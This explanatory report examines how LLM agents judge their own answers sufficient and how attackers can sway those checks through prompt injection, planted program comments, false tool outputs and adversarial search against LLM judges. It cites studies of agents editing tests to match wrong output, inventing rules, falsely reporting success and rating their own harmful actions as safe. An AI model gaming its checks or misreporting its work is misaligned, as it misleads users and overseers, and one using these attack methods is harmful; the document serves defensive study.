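# Manipulation of LLM agents through the inputs and generated code they use to judge their own answers

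## How an agent decides that its answer is good enough

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, uses tools such as web search or code execution, reads the results and decides what to do next. Companies sell such agents for programming, research and office work, where one request can set off dozens of steps that no person watches. The sufficiency check is the step at which the agent decides whether its current answer is good enough to deliver or needs more work. Much of the material it uses for this decision comes from outside the agent: files that a user uploaded, pages that the agent retrieved, and the output of code that the agent wrote to process them. Anyone who can influence this material can influence the decision, and so make the agent deliver a wrong or harmful answer or withhold a correct one.

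### The agent loop

Suppose a company employee uploads a spreadsheet of invoices from a supplier and asks an agent for the total owed. The agent writes and runs a short script that adds up the column of amounts. Then it writes a check, perhaps a few lines of code that compare the number of rows in the file with the number included in the sum. It runs the check, reads the result and decides whether to answer. If the counts differ, say because the supplier typed some amounts as text and the script skipped them, the agent corrects the script and runs both again.

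The model relies on a surrounding program, the harness, to run this code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final response or requests a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes the harness's role as "purely mechanical": it runs whatever tools the model requests and calls the model again, until the model decides to stop.

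Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs the same kind of loop, describes an example session in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first turn the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the last turn the agent only writes a message that the bug is fixed, which ends the loop. The context, which is the text the model reads before each decision, accumulates across turns. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, the earlier messages and the output of every tool. When the context nears its maximum length, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session.

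When the accounts department's agent decides whether its answer is good enough, the supplier has written a good part of the agent's context. That context contains one line from the user, the cells the agent has read from the supplier's file, the agent's own script, and whatever the script and the check printed.

### Three ways of stopping

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". Agents differ in who or what applies this condition, and *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements.

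Most commonly, the harness asks the model whether the task is complete. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, both work this way. A newer variant asks another model instead. In Claude Code, the user can set a completion condition once with the goal command. Anthropic explains that a model checks the condition after each turn, and if it does not hold, Claude starts another turn instead of returning control to the user. Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* adds that this evaluator is a separate model and that it confirms completion by reading the conversation. A second model may well catch mistakes that the first one missed, but it relies on the same conversation, including any misleading text in it.

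Other agents stop without judging whether their answer is good enough. The harness treats a final answer, or any response without tool calls, as the end of the work. Codex and Claude Code both end their ordinary turns this way. This is a weak signal of quality, and Bolin points out that the closing message may even be a question to the user. For this or a similar reason, GitHub's software has separate "task complete" and "idle" signals. Programmers are supposed to rely on the idle signal to learn that a run has ended, but it shows only that the agent has stopped processing and is ready for the next message, not whether the answer is good.

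The remaining arrangement takes the decision away from the model and relies instead on a set of tests, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues consider it more robust, though it works only where somebody can verify the output objectively. They write that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's own assessment, which the harness either asks for or infers.

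Most products also set limits that stop the loop regardless of whether the last attempt was right. Developers can cap the number of turns in a Claude Code run or the money spent on it. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production, since an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can otherwise run for a long time. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists success as one of several stopping conditions, along with a pause, an interruption, an exhausted budget and an obstacle that only the user can clear.

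In practice, these arrangements blend. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani quotes the Claude Code team's recommendation to use completion conditions that a machine can count, such as the number of tests passed, so that the agent doesn't decide for itself what is "good enough" and end the loop early. How much of the decision this takes away from the model depends on where the tests come from. An oracle test, which is known to be correct and comes from outside the agent, does take the decision away. A self-generated test, which the agent writes to check its own work, mostly leaves the decision with the model. The row count in the spreadsheet example is a self-generated test, because the agent chose what to count. It would have passed a total that included every row but added up the wrong column.

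### Where self-evaluation came from

The loop in its present form dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations of what the actions returned. For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The finish action was a sufficiency check, and nothing outside the model tested whether the answer was ready. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes agents on this pattern as repeating the cycle until they determine that they have gathered enough information.

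ReAct was meant to tie answers to facts. Earlier methods had the model reason from memory alone. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failures of one such method on a question-answering benchmark and traced 56% of them to invented facts or reasoning. They found no failures of that kind among 50 from ReAct, but 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, since the model now depended on what it retrieved instead of on its memory.

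In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and uses the feedback to rewrite it. This repeats for up to four rounds or until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. The method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. There, the model could not tell whether its solution contained an error, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source reported whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

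For programming tasks, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the agent check its answer by running code instead of rereading it. The agent has an actor that produces a solution, an evaluator that scores it and a third component that writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the actor reads before trying again. The cycle repeats until the evaluator scores the solution as correct. To score a solution, the evaluator runs it against up to six unit tests, which the model wrote itself and which are filtered to remove any that are not valid code. GPT-4 solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with this method and 80% without it.

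An experiment on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, shows that much of the method's benefit came from knowing when to stop. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems, and the full method solved 68%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, the result fell to 52%, below GPT-4 alone. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a solution was already correct, so it kept editing and made harmful changes.

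All of this work tried to improve answers on benchmarks where nobody was trying to mislead the model. Yao and colleagues warned that an agent with access to the outside world might look up private information or take harmful actions, and they confined their experiments to Wikipedia and a simulated shop. Madaan and colleagues acknowledged that bad actors could steer a model towards toxic text and that their method has no explicit guard against it. Shinn and colleagues advised others to run the generated code in an isolated environment, or sandbox, because nothing validates it before it runs. None of these warnings concerns material that somebody has prepared to change the agent's verdict on its own answer. The models in these experiments are several generations old, but the design is still in use.

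### Prompt injection and the possible attackers

Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction or as authoritative fact. It works because language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data, and an agent's context mixes the two. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of integrity, the security principle that only authorised people should be able to alter data, because user input and tool input share the same context window. Developers do label the parts. Codex, for example, gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. However, the model still receives everything as one prompt, and whether it follows these priorities depends on its training.

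Security researchers call an attack direct injection when the attacker writes to the agent as its user, and indirect injection when the attacker's text is in a web page, document or service response that the agent reads during normal work. For the sufficiency check, it helps to identify the attacker more specifically.

The attacker may be the user. An agent that a company provides to its staff or customers also works for the company, and a user's interests can differ from the company's. A dishonest employee in the accounts department, for example, might want the agent to approve an inflated total because the company will base its payment on it. He et al. count users among the possible attackers. They also note that harmful actions can follow from requests that do not break the model's safety training, which calls for different defences from those that protect a chatbot.

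The attacker may be a third party whose content an honest user gives the agent. In the example, this is the supplier, who gains if the total is too high. Xu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can write or alter at least one source the agent will read, but cannot access the system prompt, the agent's memory or the model's weights. The attacker also cannot watch the run and adjust, so the content has to be ready before the agent reads it. They consider this realistic because many agents read web pages, shared files and documents that anyone may edit.

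A supplier's file can affect the outcome without containing any instruction, because the script and the check both take their numbers from it. If the agent compares its sum with a total that the supplier entered at the foot of the sheet, agreement shows only that the file is consistent with itself. No computation on that file alone can show whether the invoices are genuine. Any input, whether numbers or text, is untrusted in this sense if someone other than the legitimate user or operator may have written it.

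Finally, the attacker may control a service that the agent calls. If some of the invoices are in euros, the agent might ask an online service for the exchange rate. Anyone who runs that service or has broken into it can return a false rate, and the script will use it without reporting an error. He and colleagues describe a flight-booking application that gets the model to prefer a worse flight by giving it false information about layovers. They also point to a tool's documentation, since the tool's maker writes it and the agent reads it as guidance. Xu and colleagues mention a related route, in which attackers publish malicious plugins to public repositories and reach every user who loads them.

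The three cases differ in who can notice that something is wrong. An honest user who knows roughly what the supplier charges may question an odd total, whoever caused it. If the user is the attacker, the company must rely on another safeguard.

### False acceptance, false rejection and what they cost

An agent's check can pass a wrong or harmful answer, which the agent then delivers (a false acceptance), or reject a right answer, so that the agent keeps working (a false rejection). Shinn and colleagues found both errors when an agent wrote its own tests. Weak tests may pass a faulty program, and a mistaken test may fail a correct one. The researchers preferred false rejections because the agent may still recognise on reflection that the test is wrong and keep its code, whereas after a false acceptance it submits the faulty program without another chance to fix it.

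The effect of an attack on the check can be worked out with a small calculation. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt is right, *a* the probability that the check accepts a right answer, and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, and it delivers that answer. Each attempt is independent of the ones before it. An attempt then passes the check with probability

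s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and it follows that

share of delivered answers that are right = (p × a) / s

average number of attempts = 1 / s

Take *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. Of 1,000 attempts at the supplier's total, 600 are right and 540 of these pass; 400 are wrong and 80 of these pass. The check therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 87% (540 of the 620 answers that pass), and the agent needs 1.6 attempts on average instead of one. The other 13% of accepted answers are wrong. Shinn and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, and 13% falls between the rates they measured for self-written tests, 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, another collection of Python problems.

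An attacker can change either probability. In the second row of the table, the attacker makes the check accept wrong answers more often, and in the third, reject most of the right ones. The last column assumes a limit of four attempts and gives the share of tasks that end without an accepted answer, which is (1 − s)⁴.

| | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Delivered answers that are right | Average attempts | Nothing accepted in four attempts |
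|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.2 | 87% | 1.6 | 2% |
| More false acceptance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 63% | 1.2 | under 0.1% |
| More false rejection | 0.3 | 0.2 | 69% | 3.8 | 30% |

If the check accepts 80% of wrong answers, accuracy falls to 63%. The check is then nearly worthless, because delivering every first attempt would give 60%. The run also gets shorter, so the agent looks quicker and more confident to the user, and neither the bill nor the running time indicates a problem.

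More false rejections raise the agent's running costs, because it makes 3.8 attempts per answer instead of 1.6. Attackers may want this, as in termination poisoning, where planted text keeps an agent working on a task it has already finished. Accuracy also falls, to 69%. The check is no more lenient towards wrong answers, but each time it rejects a right answer, a later wrong one gets another chance to be accepted.

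Both results follow from one relation. The ratio of right to wrong among delivered answers is

(p / (1 − p)) × (a / b)

so that accuracy depends on the check only through *a*/*b*, the factor by which it favours right answers over wrong ones. Without an attack this factor is 4.5. More false acceptance cuts it to about 1.1 and more false rejection to 1.5. At a factor of 1 the check might as well not exist, and below 1 the agent would do better to deliver its first attempt.

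The weakest assumption in the calculation is that attempts are independent. Reflexion is designed to make them dependent in a helpful way, because the agent learns from each attempt. With the supplier's spreadsheet, dependence is at least as likely to hurt. Every attempt reads the same file, so a layout or planted content that misleads the agent once will probably mislead it again. In the extreme case, the agent gets 60% of files right on every attempt and the other 40% wrong on every attempt. If it retries without limit, the check eventually accepts an answer for every file, and accuracy is 60% no matter how good the check is, as long as it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. With the original values of *a* and *b*, the agent would average 2.7 attempts per file. The calculation also holds *p* fixed at 0.6, as if the attacker could influence only the check, but the supplier's file feeds both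 the script and the check.

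## How often self-checks fail without an attacker

Measuring an attack's effect on an agent's check requires knowing how often the check fails without an attack. If an agent delivers a wrong total for 25 of every 100 supplier files without interference and for 40 with it, the attack accounts for 15 of the 40 wrong totals. The probabilities in the calculation above were invented, but several research groups have measured real ones, mostly on programming tasks, where hidden tests can show afterwards whether the agent was right.

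### Two errors in a self-generated test

A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce for it. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with both parts. If the input doesn't expose a fault, a wrong program passes. If the expected output is wrong, a correct program fails, and the agent damages it while trying to repair it. In the paper's example, a function should find the next palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) after a given number. The faulty version works for multiples of 10, so it passes a test with 120 but fails one with 123.

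The row count check from the spreadsheet example accepts a wrong answer when the script adds up the wrong column. If the agent forgets that the column headings take up a row, it expects one invoice too many and rejects a correct script.

Prasad and colleagues found that the inputs most likely to expose a fault are unusual cases, for which models have the most trouble working out the correct output. An agent that writes harder tests to prevent false acceptances can therefore expect more false rejections.

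*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, a 2026 study of program repair, divides the errors more finely. It lists tests that expect the wrong output or error message, tests that never reach the faulty line, and tests that reach it without the conditions that trigger the bug. Some tests make a comparison that passes on both the faulty and the repaired program.

The order in which an agent writes its script and its check also matters. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote after seeing a faulty program with tests they wrote after seeing the corrected one. Of the tests based on faulty code, an average of 3.84% passed the faulty version and failed the corrected one. Only 2.98% did the opposite and would have caught the bug. The rest did not distinguish between the two versions. An agent that writes its script first is in the same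 position as these models, since it has already seen the possibly faulty script when it writes the check.

### Correct tests and the agent's own

In Reflexion, described above, an agent revised its programs using tests it wrote itself. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, object that Reflexion also consulted hidden oracle tests before repairing a program, so its results do not show what self-generated tests achieve alone. They compared self-generated tests with oracle tests on four models. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description. If a test failed, the model received the input, expected output and actual output, and revised the program. The researchers then repeated the procedure with oracle tests.

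The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after two rounds of revision. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more hidden tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The last column gives the percentage of problems for which the model's own tests all had correct expected outputs.

| Benchmark and model | First attempt | With oracle tests | With own tests | Own test sets without a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
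| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 49.4 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 44.5 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 76.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 58.5 |
| MBPP+, Llama 3 70B | 71.2 | 78.6 | 63.8 | 51.9 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 44.4 |

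Oracle tests helped every model on both benchmarks. When the models used tests they had written themselves, they did worse than on their first attempt in seven of eight cases and no better in the eighth.

Individual tests were fairly accurate, with the right expected output in 85% to 90% of cases on HumanEval and 77% to 87% on MBPP. But one wrong expected output in a set of ten tests is enough to fail a correct program. If GPT-4o's errors on HumanEval had been spread at random, only 34% of its test sets would have been free of errors. In fact 59% were, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in particular problems.

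The damage also depends on how often the first attempt is right. On the original HumanEval tests, GPT-4o solved 92% of problems at the first attempt, but 41% of the test sets it wrote contained a wrong output. Even if every wrong program had a faulty test set, about a third of the problems would have had a correct program that failed its tests. At most 8% had a program that needed repair. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o solved only 46.0% at first, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real fault, and revision raised the result to 48.0%. The other three models' results on LiveCodeBench fell by 2.4 to 6.5 points after revision.

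Shinn and colleagues had preferred false rejections because the agent might notice that the test was wrong and keep its code. In this experiment, the models often changed the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended at 86.6% on HumanEval+ when it learned only that its program had failed, and at 79.3% when it also saw the details, including the mistaken expected output. Chen, Tao and colleagues then withheld both the verdict and the expected output, and showed the models only the program's intermediate values. All four models gained 0.5 to 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, but results on the easier benchmarks were mixed.

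Later work shows that self-generated tests can help if the procedure allows for their errors. Prasad and colleagues had the model predict each expected output eight times and discarded the test unless more than half of the predictions agreed. They kept a revision only if the program then passed more of the tests overall. With this procedure and a model trained to write the tests, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 12.9 percentage points more of the faulty programs in a difficult set than it did when debugging without tests. SecGent, the system presented in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), writes its tests before the program and does not change them afterwards. It has one test for function and one for security, and keeps a repair only if one result improves and the other does not get worse. Repair under these rules raised the share of programs that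 were both correct and secure by up to 6.7%.

The benefit of tests that agents choose to write is hard to detect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Other differences between the models could explain this gap, so the researchers also changed the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems whether or not they asked it to write tests. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it solved 13 fewer problems and read 49% less text. None of the changes in instructions made a statistically significant difference to the number of problems solved, although the data are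 consistent with a loss of up to six percentage points for Kimi. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests.

The contents of the test files may partly explain this. They contained more print statements than assertions, which fail if a condition does not hold. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the problems it solved. The model has to read each printed value and decide whether it looks right, so much of what looks like testing depends on the model's own judgement.

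### Runs that passed their own checks and were wrong

In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Kimi-K2-Instruct on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. In 440 runs (88.0%), the agent wrote and ran tests and revised its code changes in response. In 157 of those runs (35.7%), the final changes were still wrong. Mao and colleagues call this "self-deceptive debugging" and attribute it to checking from a single line of reasoning. The count does not establish that cause, nor does it show that the agent's tests had passed in all 157 runs. They give the model's overall success rate as 63.2%. If that figure covers the same runs, the agent succeeded in 64% of the runs where it tested and revised its changes, and in 55% of the other 60. Some of that gap may reflect which problems prompted the agent to test.

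In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined why agents' self-checks fail. They gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of calculating how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their code. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent evaluation. Three LLM judges classified how the agent's own checks had gone wrong in each failed run, and a run could fall into several categories. The judges were unanimous on 104 runs and another model decided the remaining 145, so the percentages for each category are approximate.

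| Failure of the agent's check | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests omitted relevant cases | 73.1% | A program tested only on a regular cube failed on a distorted shape |
| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | The agent took symmetry and similar properties as proof that the formulation was right |
| The test shared an error or unchecked assumption with the program | 28.5% | Both misread the same material parameter |
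| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit | 12.0% | A correct expected value gave way to one that matched the wrong output |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | An untested late change produced impossible negative values |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | The tolerance was so wide that an answer of zero would have passed |

The row count in the accounts department belongs in the first two categories, and more tests could catch what it misses. They would not help if the agent made the same mistake in both the script and the check, such as treating amounts that include tax as amounts that exclude it.

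The runs in which agents changed their tests point to a harder problem, because a failed test does not show by itself whether the program or the test is wrong. An agent has to be able to overrule its own tests, since Chen, Tao and colleagues found wrong outputs in roughly half of the test sets. But an agent that can do this can also explain away a correct test.

A model that writes programs well may still test them poorly. Hamdi and colleagues also had 15 models write programs and tests separately, without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both. In a further trial, one of these two models wrote the program and the other tested it without seeing the source code or the programmer's conversation. With Astra as programmer, the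 estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra when each worked alone without running code. The trial did not include a single agent with the same computing budget, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. The tester still approved wrong programs in 6 of 85 runs with Astra as programmer and in 10 of 85 with Fable as programmer.

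Office work gives an agent fewer signals that something is wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in a company's business management software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The software returned an error for a misspelt field or a malformed request, but not for a poor decision or a breach of company policy. In one case the agent invented a rule to store damaged LED boards in the fridge, and its code ran without errors. The study suggests that training on programming tasks teaches models to treat a task as complete once the code runs. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

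Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve the problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed, either before or after the work, and one version told them to look for faults. All the agents overestimated their success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The pattern persists in newer models. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents carry one software project through 5 to 15 successive requests, and the best of nine models completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

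### Checks that reject every answer

These studies all looked at agents checking a particular answer. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a verifier, a program that decides whether any proposed solution to a task is valid. They tested 19 models on 222 tasks that involved calling tools, changing records or repairing code, and ran the resulting verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases. Many of these cases were valid solutions that differed from the obvious one.

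Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Acceptance was lowest on tasks that change records, at 27.7% on average. In the earlier calculation, these verifiers would often have a low *b* and a low *a*, so the answers they accept are fairly reliable but take many attempts to get.

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, a pattern the averages don't show. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected every solution. An agent that relied on such a verifier would never accept a right answer, however many times it tried.

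The agents had tested their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers that enforced a rule the task did not contain, to see why the tests missed the problem. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that obeyed the invented rule, which Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. In one coding task, the verifier rejected legitimate changes to one kind of file, but the agent's tests only changed other files. More tests of the same kind would also have passed. Tests with invalid solutions would not have exposed the error either, because rejecting those is correct even if the verifier does it for the wrong reason.

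The agent submitted the other eight verifiers without having seen any of them accept a valid solution. In a banking task, the agent had used up its allowed test runs. Its verifier's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent acknowledged in its final message that its testing was incomplete. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases show how false rejections arise but not how often each cause occurs.

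The accounts agent could make the same mistake. If its check requires every amount to be positive, and the agent tests it only on ordinary invoices, the check will wrongly reject the first credit note a supplier includes, because a credit note is a negative amount that reduces the sum owed.

### Self-attribution bias

An agent usually checks its work in the same conversation where it produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this alone can make the verdict more favourable. Earlier research had shown that models tend to prefer their own outputs, but this may be because those outputs are better or their style is familiar. To rule out both explanations, the researchers kept the work the same and changed only its place in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presents a patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the other arrangements,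 the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, or the model writes and rates it within a single response.

A follow-up question could prompt milder ratings of anything, which might explain the bias, so Khullar and colleagues put other models' patches in the same positions. The bias was then much smaller and often disappeared. In some tests with simulated computer use, though, models also gave milder ratings to actions they had not generated. Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference. In the baseline arrangement, average ratings stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself or another author.

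In one experiment, models rated patches for SWE-bench problems, and hidden tests determined which patches were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the ratings' ability to separate correct from wrong patches scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose more for wrong patches, which the check is meant to catch, than for correct ones. Allowing the model more reasoning before it answered did not consistently reduce this bias.

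In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

These experiments used short conversations, and the models rated patches without running them. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions, in which an agent also sees test results and summaries of its earlier work. A failed test might counteract the bias, which probably has more effect when the model has to interpret a printed value.

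### What an attacker could exploit

Two of these studies included adversarial material. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own work as when a user presented it in a new conversation. The planted text only had to influence the code, because the model was already lenient towards its own work. Yin and colleagues included solutions designed to fool a verifier, for example by faking signs of success. The verifiers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of these, depending on the model. The attacker in that test had no influence on how the agent wrote its verifier, whereas the supplier's file is already in the agent's context when it writes its check.

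None of these studies tested how an attacker might use the other failures, so what follows is inference. Shared errors look the most useful. If the supplier's file misdescribes its own contents and the agent believes the description, the script and the check will probably agree on the same wrong total. An attacker could also exploit gaps in coverage with a file that is misleading in a respect the agent never tests. If the agent has wrong expectations or invents rules, unusual but legitimate content could make it reject a correct total and keep working, or change a script that was right.

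An attacker who must prepare the file in advance needs predictable failures, and there is some evidence that failures are predictable. In the finite-element study, 14 of 15 models solved one task in all five attempts without running code, while all the models together solved another in only 4 of 75 attempts. GPT-4o's wrong tests for HumanEval were also concentrated on certain problems. This suggests that some kinds of material mislead agents repeatedly, and an attacker could look for them by trying files on a similar agent. These studies do not show whether weaknesses found on one agent carry over to another.

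## Text that sways the agent's verdict on an answer

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or approves an answer, whether its own or another model's. Its instructions share one context with the answer and the material the answer is based on, which exposes the verdict to prompt injection. For example, if a cell in a supplier's file contains a claim that the figures are reliable, an accounts agent has to decide how much weight to give that claim when it reviews its total.

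Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey that screened 863 works and selected 45, write the verdict as

R = P(X, C)

where X is the answer or answers under review, C is the context (instructions, criteria and examples) and R is the result. The formula keeps X and C apart, but the model receives them joined together, so text in X can work as if it belonged to C. Ordinary security measures don't help. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, a digital signature only confirms that the content came from its author, and here the author is the attacker.

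Planted text can tell the judge which verdict to reach, for example by naming a score. It can also falsely claim that an expert wrote the answer or that somebody has already checked it. Changes that don't look like instructions, such as new variable names in a program or a different tone in a letter, can also shift a score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) similarly separates instruction attacks from content attacks, because a filter can search for the typical wording of a command but not for a misleading context. In practice the two overlap, since the content attacks in that work also end in a command.

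### Commands to the judge

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked five judges on four tasks, including rating search answers and reviewing code. The judges evaluated only text written by others. They tried each attack 200 times on each judge and counted an attempt as successful if the score moved by at least two points or the verdict in a comparison changed. The simplest attack was a plain command. The most elaborate was an adaptive search that varied its text over many rounds and used the judge's responses to select the most effective versions.

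| Judge | Success of a plain command | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

The highest rate, 73.8%, was on an open model with only 4 billion parameters. It also depends on a generous definition of success, which counts a score that rises from 4 to 6 even though an agent that requires an 8 would keep working. On this model, the search changed the verdict in only 35.6% of cases. In a later thesis, Maloyan gives the 73.8% a margin of error of about six points either way and concludes that the data cannot distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3 Opus.

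The attack's success also depends on what the attacker can change. Averaged over all judges and tasks, the adaptive search succeeded in 53.2% of attempts when the attacker wrote only the content under review, and in 68.5% when the attacker could change the judge's instructions. The last column of the table averages 59%, which suggests that the table combines both situations. The accounts department's supplier can write only content, so 53.2% is the better guide for that case.

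Because the supplier cannot watch the agent's run, they would have to carry out the search on another model first. Text that worked on one open model worked on another in 58.3% of cases, and on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in 35.2%. Al Masoud and colleagues report higher rates for JudgeDeceiver, an attack on judges that choose the best of several answers. Text optimised on Llama 3 8B succeeded against Claude 3 Sonnet in 88% of cases and against GPT-4 in 79%. Weaknesses found on one judge can therefore carry over to another, at least among models from 2023 to 2025.

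Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks on a wider range of tasks. They added the attacks to answers they had confirmed were poor, then gave these to judges in two formats. When the judge scored one answer at a time, the strongest attack raised the score in 94.6% of cases. When the judge compared the poor answer with a good reference answer, it failed to choose the good one in 51.1% of cases, though this figure includes any mistakes it would have made without the attack. The survey also concludes, from other work, that scoring a single answer is easier to manipulate than comparing two. An agent usually checks a single answer for sufficiency, which is the weaker format.

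The judges' failure rate also depended on the kind of task. In comparisons, they failed most often on summaries of code (74.0%) and of ordinary text (69.6%), and least often on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge (28% to 31%). Planted text can sway a judge more easily when the judge has to weigh relevance and completeness than when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

### False authority in program comments

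Comments do not change what a program does, so they should not affect whether a judge considers it correct. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with 2,000 programs in five languages that people had submitted to a programming contest for beginners. Half of the programs were correct. The researchers removed the original comments and added one that asserted that the code was correct, named an expert or a beginner as its author, or misdescribed the task. In other versions, they replaced the variable names with random letters. The judges saw the task and the code, but no reference solution.

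The table shows the results for C++. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the 2025 preprint by Moon and colleagues.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong programs that the judge rejected** | | | |
| Unchanged | 58.4% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| Comment asserts that the code is correct | 49.0% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Comment names an expert as author | 57.6% | 67.8% | 80.0% |
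| Variables renamed | 52.8% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| **Correct programs that the judge accepted** | | | |
| Unchanged | 89.5% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
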